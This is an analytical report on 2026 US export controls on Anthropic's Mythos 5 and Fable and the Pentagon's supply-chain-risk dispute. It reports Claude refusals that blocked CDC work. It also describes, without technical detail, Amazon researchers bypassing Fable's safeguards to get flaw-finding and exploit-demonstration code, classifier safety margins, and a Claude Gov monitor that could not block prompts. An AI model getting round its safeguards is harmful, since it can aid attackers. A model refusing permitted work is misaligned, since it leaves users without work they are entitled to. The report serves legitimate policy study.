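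On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. The new letter, described in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

### A letter to one company

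The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules on which items need a licence and for which destinations. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment. Those letters concern particular customers, mostly in China, and often come before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign person in the world.

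Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about such use, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person regardless of country. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

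In a letter to Lutnick, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and what would count as grounds for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, so they would have had a say in whether Anthropic got a licence, but the decision to require one did not need their approval.

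### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Canada uses Fable, their prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back. The model stays on the servers, so it is unclear what Anthropic has exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the model weights, because they are the technology itself. Showing them to a foreign employee in California could be a deemed export, even if the weights never left the country. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

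Some of the models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and named no controlled items that the answers might help to build. Even if some answers do qualify, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones.

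The government therefore needed to treat access itself as an export to reach ordinary users, and this is the weakest of the three theories. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, the export control bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department already had that power.

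The government's best argument is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it a huge number of prompts and training its own model on the answers. With enough access, the rival gets some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. That is a good reply under the existing rules, but distillation may now be common enough to justify new ones.

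Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that it "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If so, Anthropic could have kept both models online. But a company threatened with criminal penalties has a strong reason to assume the order applies broadly, so a vague order can restrict more than a precise one would.

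No court settled the question, so the department can still use the same legal theory against another developer. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had ended similarly.

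### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called the method narrow and its results minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

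David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

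The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's source said the company received no details of the threat on the 1 p.m. call. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier talks were about Amazon's report and the government never explained why it considered the report a national security matter.

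Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker might obtain. Fable has the same abilities as Mythos 5 but restricts them with safeguards, and a small gap in those safeguards could be a sign of bigger ones. Amazon's report convinced officials that more dangerous bypasses would soon follow, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

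Testing before the release is more relevant to that fear. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also says somebody will probably find one eventually, which is the danger that worried officials. The government has published no evidence that anyone had found one, so on the public record the company has the better case about Amazon's finding.

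The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the risks of "the dissemination of the model". The legal ground about foreign military intelligence also fits the earlier worry about Chinese access to Mythos better than it fits a flaw in Fable's safeguards.

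### What defenders lost

Security professionals objected that the order took a useful tool away from people who fix software. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often writes code to prove the flaw is real. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do this ordinary work. Moussouris argued that any fix for the bypass would make the model less useful to defenders.

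Stamos said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Attackers would not face the same limit, since Chinese developers and state-backed hackers are unlikely to give up similar tools. The argument is persuasive for routine work that many models can do, but less so for a model's most advanced abilities, because an attacker with Mythos might find and use a flaw before the software's owner could fix it. Project Glasswing exists because of that risk, and the order interrupted it too.

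Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. They reportedly included red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. Their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off parts of an American intelligence agency. The NSA had been pushing for export controls, according to reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

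The practical loss was probably modest. Defenders had had access to Mythos 5 for only three days, and one of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed. A longer ban would have done more harm, particularly to organizations abroad that the partial release on 26 June left out.

### What Anthropic did to get the order lifted

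Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable's classifiers already had a wide "safety margin", deliberately blocking many requests that were probably innocent to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic says the bypass only let through requests within this margin. If so, the fix mainly stopped Fable from doing work that was unlikely to hurt anyone.

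Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published no such assessment. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of them than did the officials who ordered the shutdown. When asked whether the export bureau had analysed the models, Kessler said this was CAISI's job.

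Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign technical staff to help the testers, quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. It also committed to providing computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and to working on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

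Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would have supported its side of the dispute, but the government had not published one of its own.

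Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists only three commitments. Anthropic must look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm is not neutral, because it represented Legion LegalTech against the government, but DW also reports the three commitments and the threat to reimpose controls.

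### Fast enforcement without a published standard

The government acted quickly. Anthropic took both models down less than five hours after receiving the letter and about a day after Jassy's call with Bessent. By comparison, Sandia's warnings about nuclear missiles on alert bombers went unheeded for 16 years. If a model were helping people attack hospitals or power stations, a government would need to act within hours. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

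It is harder to say that the government was enforcing a standard. The first letter set no test for Anthropic to pass. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think no developer can provide. They later accepted a classifier that stops one technique nearly every time, along with promises about the future. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. That is the beginning of a standard, but nobody has published how to measure that level.

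Restricting access by nationality also didn't fit the danger that officials described, because a flaw in Fable's safeguards would work equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order and still sold the flawed model to Americans. Peter Swire told Scientific American that the government's real goal was to block everyone, including Americans. If so, the government depended on Anthropic being unable to verify its customers' nationality, and the same order might do much less against a company that can.

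*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day of the partial release, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Kessler later warned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stay out of the review process in Executive Order 14409. That process is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines it now has reason to expect a letter restricting its models.

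In September Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic again. "They've done what we asked," he said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." A company can respond to these remarks by keeping officials happy, but it can't tell from them how safe its next model has to be.

The episode shows that the government can force a safety improvement quickly and without a settled standard. The government did not need secrecy to act quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that, once officials know which technical features concern them, they could publish a control in an existing temporary category of the export rules. Developers would then know roughly which features would trigger the control, and the department could still act urgently against a model that had them.

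On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls of its own, open for comment until 15 November. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. The draft covers running a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad, but explicitly excludes use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of use that Lutnick's letter stopped. It also exempts technology that is already public. China may still limit foreign access to its best models, which officials reportedly discussed with Alibaba and other companies in July.

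The order did not lead Anthropic to drop any of the nine safety practices. The company tightened Fable's refusals, which made the model somewhat less useful to defenders, and promised government testers earlier access to some future models and their safeguards. It published its own account of the bypass and opened a programme for outside researchers to report others. The government did not make its evidence public, and officials will now hear about some misuse before the public does. Anthropic can still hold a model back, but it can keep one on sale only while the Commerce Department does not object.

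## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In March 2026, three months before the export order, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a company from government work. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The dispute tests whether a supplier's usage policy can bind a military customer. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute, and they disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

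### From trusted supplier to supply-chain risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of their access came through partners such as Palantir, which sells data software to the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

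Anthropic had little practical control over what the Pentagon did with Claude. Claude Gov had only a monitor in place of the commercial models' live safeguards. The monitor gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

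In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a lawful-use clause. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The dispute worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that an Anthropic executive then raised concerns with Palantir about the part Anthropic's technology had played. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,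 and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to its technology's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

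Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

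Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It drew on a four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no court has decided whether it could force a developer to give up its limits on use.

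The government would have the strongest case if it demanded priority for a product that Anthropic already sells. Removing a usage policy would go further, because the company would have to sell on terms it had rejected. Making Anthropic train a model without certain refusals would go further still, because the company would have to create a new product. A developer can ordinarily protect a safeguard by refusing to sell to a customer who wants it removed. A compulsory order would take away that option, so the threat to issue one was the more serious of Hegseth's two threats for safety practices.

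The threats are also hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would treat Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The government could answer that an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. But an official who expected sabotage would probably not want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software. The threats are easier to understand as two ways of getting Anthropic to sign.

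### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, and the law limits what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own limits, a commander's options would depend on which company's model was running.

Limits also need interpreting. It isn't obvious whether searching a million phone records for one suspect is mass surveillance, or whether a drone is fully autonomous if an officer approves the area but not the target. Someone might have to decide such questions in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even a modest policy can leave a commander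 unsure whether a tool is available.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses, but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Anthropic had offered to give up the Pentagon's business, as Amodei repeatedly proposed helping the department move to another supplier.

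Anthropic defended its two exceptions in different ways. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. This is like a crane maker's load limit. The developer has seen the model fail in testing and may know its weaknesses better than the customer does. Such a limit should end once the model is reliable enough, and the Pentagon could reply that its own testers should judge when that is. But Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office the year before, which weakens that reply.

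Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in watching Americans, in ways that legislators had not foreseen. For example, agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A shortage of analysts used to limit what an agency could learn from such records, but a model can read all of them and combine them with others. An agency could therefore stay within the law while doing something Congress never considered. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

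Anthropic has a better claim to set the limit on weapons than on surveillance. It knows how often Claude makes mistakes, but has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate. The executive branch is also a poor judge of that, because it would be deciding how closely it may watch the people who are supposed to hold it to account.

A third view is that Congress should settle both questions. The Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a statute would bind every agency and supplier. Anthropic's limits cover only Claude, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A statute would also fit the Pentagon's stated position, because a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer include a use that Congress had outlawed.

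Congress legislates slowly and has trouble supervising classified programmes. Until it acts, a lawful-use clause leaves the executive to interpret existing law, while a usage policy gives a company some of that power. The least bad rule for now is probably the ordinary one for contracts, under which the supplier may refuse to sell on certain terms, the government may refuse to buy, and neither punishes the other. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute in February by declining to buy and taking no further action.

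### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used powers under two laws, which led to two court cases. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power. It accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what Congress had authorized.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
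|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure to protect military technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
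| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It needed two because Congress had sent challenges under the 2018 law directly to the appeals court. On 26 March, Lin blocked the designation challenged in California while that case continued. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to do the same for the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

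Neither law went as far as Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* recounts that government lawyers told the California court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. By the time of Lin's first order, though, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. The company feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Signing would therefore have served its commercial interest, so competition for customers does not explain why it kept the limits.

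### The California ruling

Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop hostile actors from secretly tampering with military systems, while Anthropic had argued openly over the terms of a contract. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or insisting on particular terms.

She also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not do either. After it hands over a finished model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, it has to train a new version. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model then test that version before anyone uses it in operations.

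By the summer the government had largely dropped its claim about backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The government still argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers said the company might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a model before delivery.

Lin thought the officials' conduct undercut this. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and agencies were talking to Anthropic about its Mythos model by April. Parts of the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, were still using a version of Mythos in June. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. They had also given it no chance to respond beforehand, and nothing in their records showed that they had seriously considered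 a milder measure.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, whose wording is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

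The majority counted these restrictions as manipulating a product so as to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the Pentagon is exposed to Anthropic's choices whenever it upgrades, even if nobody can alter the version it already has.

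The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had later received the evidence and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It accepted that he could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every contractor's use of Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had suggested a simpler remedy at the May hearing: if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it.

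Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The statute's wording partly supports the majority. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But every software company shapes how its product works, so the majority's reading could cover almost any supplier. The remaining limit is that the agency head must find the exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable, and the court did not demand much from Hegseth on either point. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for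 a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's deliberations points to a different kind of threat.

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law but disagreed with her about motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy of AI safety. The ultimatum supports that finding, because Hegseth named both the penalty and the way to avoid it two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin's explanation better fits the breadth of the response. A ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to keep Claude out of military systems, and Michael complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The refusal probably triggered the penalty, and anger at the publicity probably made it harsher.

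On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until the court acts.

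### Safeguards after delivery

A developer's safety work continues after it delivers a model, and may include watching for misuse, releasing a safer version or tightening the model's refusals. The appeals court did not rule on each of these practices, but its reasoning is relevant to all of them.

Refusals are the safety practice most at risk. If a trained restriction that blocks a government task is a supply-chain risk whatever its purpose, the definition could also cover a refusal to help make biological weapons. The Pentagon is unlikely to object to that refusal, but it would then survive because officials approve of it, and a developer could not assume that the law protects safeguards officials dislike. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits from the start, but this did not help it.

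The 2018 law also covers extracting data to "surveil" a product's use. The Pentagon could reasonably worry that a developer receiving alerts from a classified network could learn what the military was doing. Claude Gov avoided this problem by keeping the risk scores from Anthropic, but as a result, only the agency using the model can see signs of misuse. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances could review the scores without giving the developer access.

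Updates are a harder problem. If a developer can't reach its model remotely, the model is safe from remote sabotage, but the developer can't repair it remotely either. If Anthropic found after delivery that Claude could be tricked into revealing secrets, it would have to offer a new version, which is where the majority saw the risk. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Testing is a good safeguard against crude tampering but a weaker one against behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, which testers may never produce. The chance of missing such behaviour is the Pentagon's best technical argument, but it applies to every developer's models and gives no reason to single out Anthropic.

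Suppliers may respond by removing safeguards from the military versions of their models before anyone asks. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in a narrow definition of risk, but Henderson raised much the same concern. The ruling lets an agency exclude a supplier, but it does not order any developer to remove a safeguard, and it does not affect the models that companies sell to the public.

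During the negotiations, Anthropic dropped all but two of its usage limits for the Pentagon. Because Anthropic kept those two, the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Claude. The Pentagon and its contractors continued testing before deployment. Before the dispute began, monitoring of Claude Gov had already moved to where Anthropic could not see it. The lawsuits made the dispute unusually public because the government filed its whole record of the decision in open court.

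## Contracts for lawful use and the military rules they rely on

Anthropic's main competitors agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. Under such a contract, the limits on use come mostly from the law and the Pentagon's own policies instead of the developer's usage policy. Congress wrote some of those rules, and only Congress can change them. Others are directives and memoranda that one official can rewrite or waive, so a contract's protections can weaken even if nobody amends it.

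### The prototype contracts of July 2025

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The public knew little about the terms until The Intercept, an American news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

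The Pentagon and the companies were to exchange information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets based on military tasks and brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. The companies would report on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for using AI. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

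Some of this could make the models safer. A developer that has never seen military data cannot tell how often its model misreads such data, and Khlaaf and Myers West had complained that developers test general abilities instead of particular uses. But the supplier and the buyer, who both want the product to work, do this testing together.

The contracts also provided for "risk forecasting", in which the companies predict what dangers their next models might bring so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies had so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race. She also doubted whether developers whose models had just broken into other companies' networks were fit to design safeguards. Her objection is a good reason not to let the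 companies decide which risks are acceptable, but a weaker reason to refuse their forecasts, because often only the developer has seen the unreleased model. An outside evaluator with access could check the forecasts, but The Intercept's account of the contracts mentions none.

All four contracts also called for "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, said this cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI claim to have set. The wording doesn't contradict those limits, since a supply truck or an unarmed drone can also be autonomous. But outsiders can't tell from it which systems the companies were helping to build. Later amendments added more products, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality.

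### What OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI signed an amended agreement covering classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The day after signing, the company published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added clauses on surveillance.

OpenAI says the Pentagon may not use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It says it can enforce these limits itself. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

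OpenAI claimed that this gave it more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit for technical safeguards, since Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. A classifier can stop a forbidden request, while a contract term only gives the company grounds to complain if it later finds out about a violation.

The published contract text is less reassuring. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi called the Pentagon's similar demand on Anthropic "highly unusual language". The Intercept objects that OpenAI's deal ultimately permits whatever the government considers legal. Whether this objection is right depends on the contract's later clauses.

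The objection is mostly right about weapons. OpenAI's published text forbids letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. If no rule requires it in a given case, the clause prohibits nothing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) points out that Altman's phrase, "human responsibility for the use of force", stayed close to existing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons.

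OpenAI answers that its models could not run such a weapon, because they stay in the cloud and a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. Keeping models in the cloud helps, but a model in a data centre could still send orders to a drone over a radio link until an enemy jammed the link. Bloomberg notes that cloud networks can run automated decision-making, although people can cut them off more easily if something goes wrong.

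The objection is weaker on surveillance. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied even that to existing law. Under the March addition, the Pentagon understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This appears to prohibit a practice that agencies had treated as lawful, and it addresses one of Anthropic's main worries. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another unaddressed, that a model might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

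OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood in February 2026, so later policy changes would not loosen its limits. In the published text, only the directive on autonomous weapons is dated. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy applies at the time. Unpublished clauses may settle the point.

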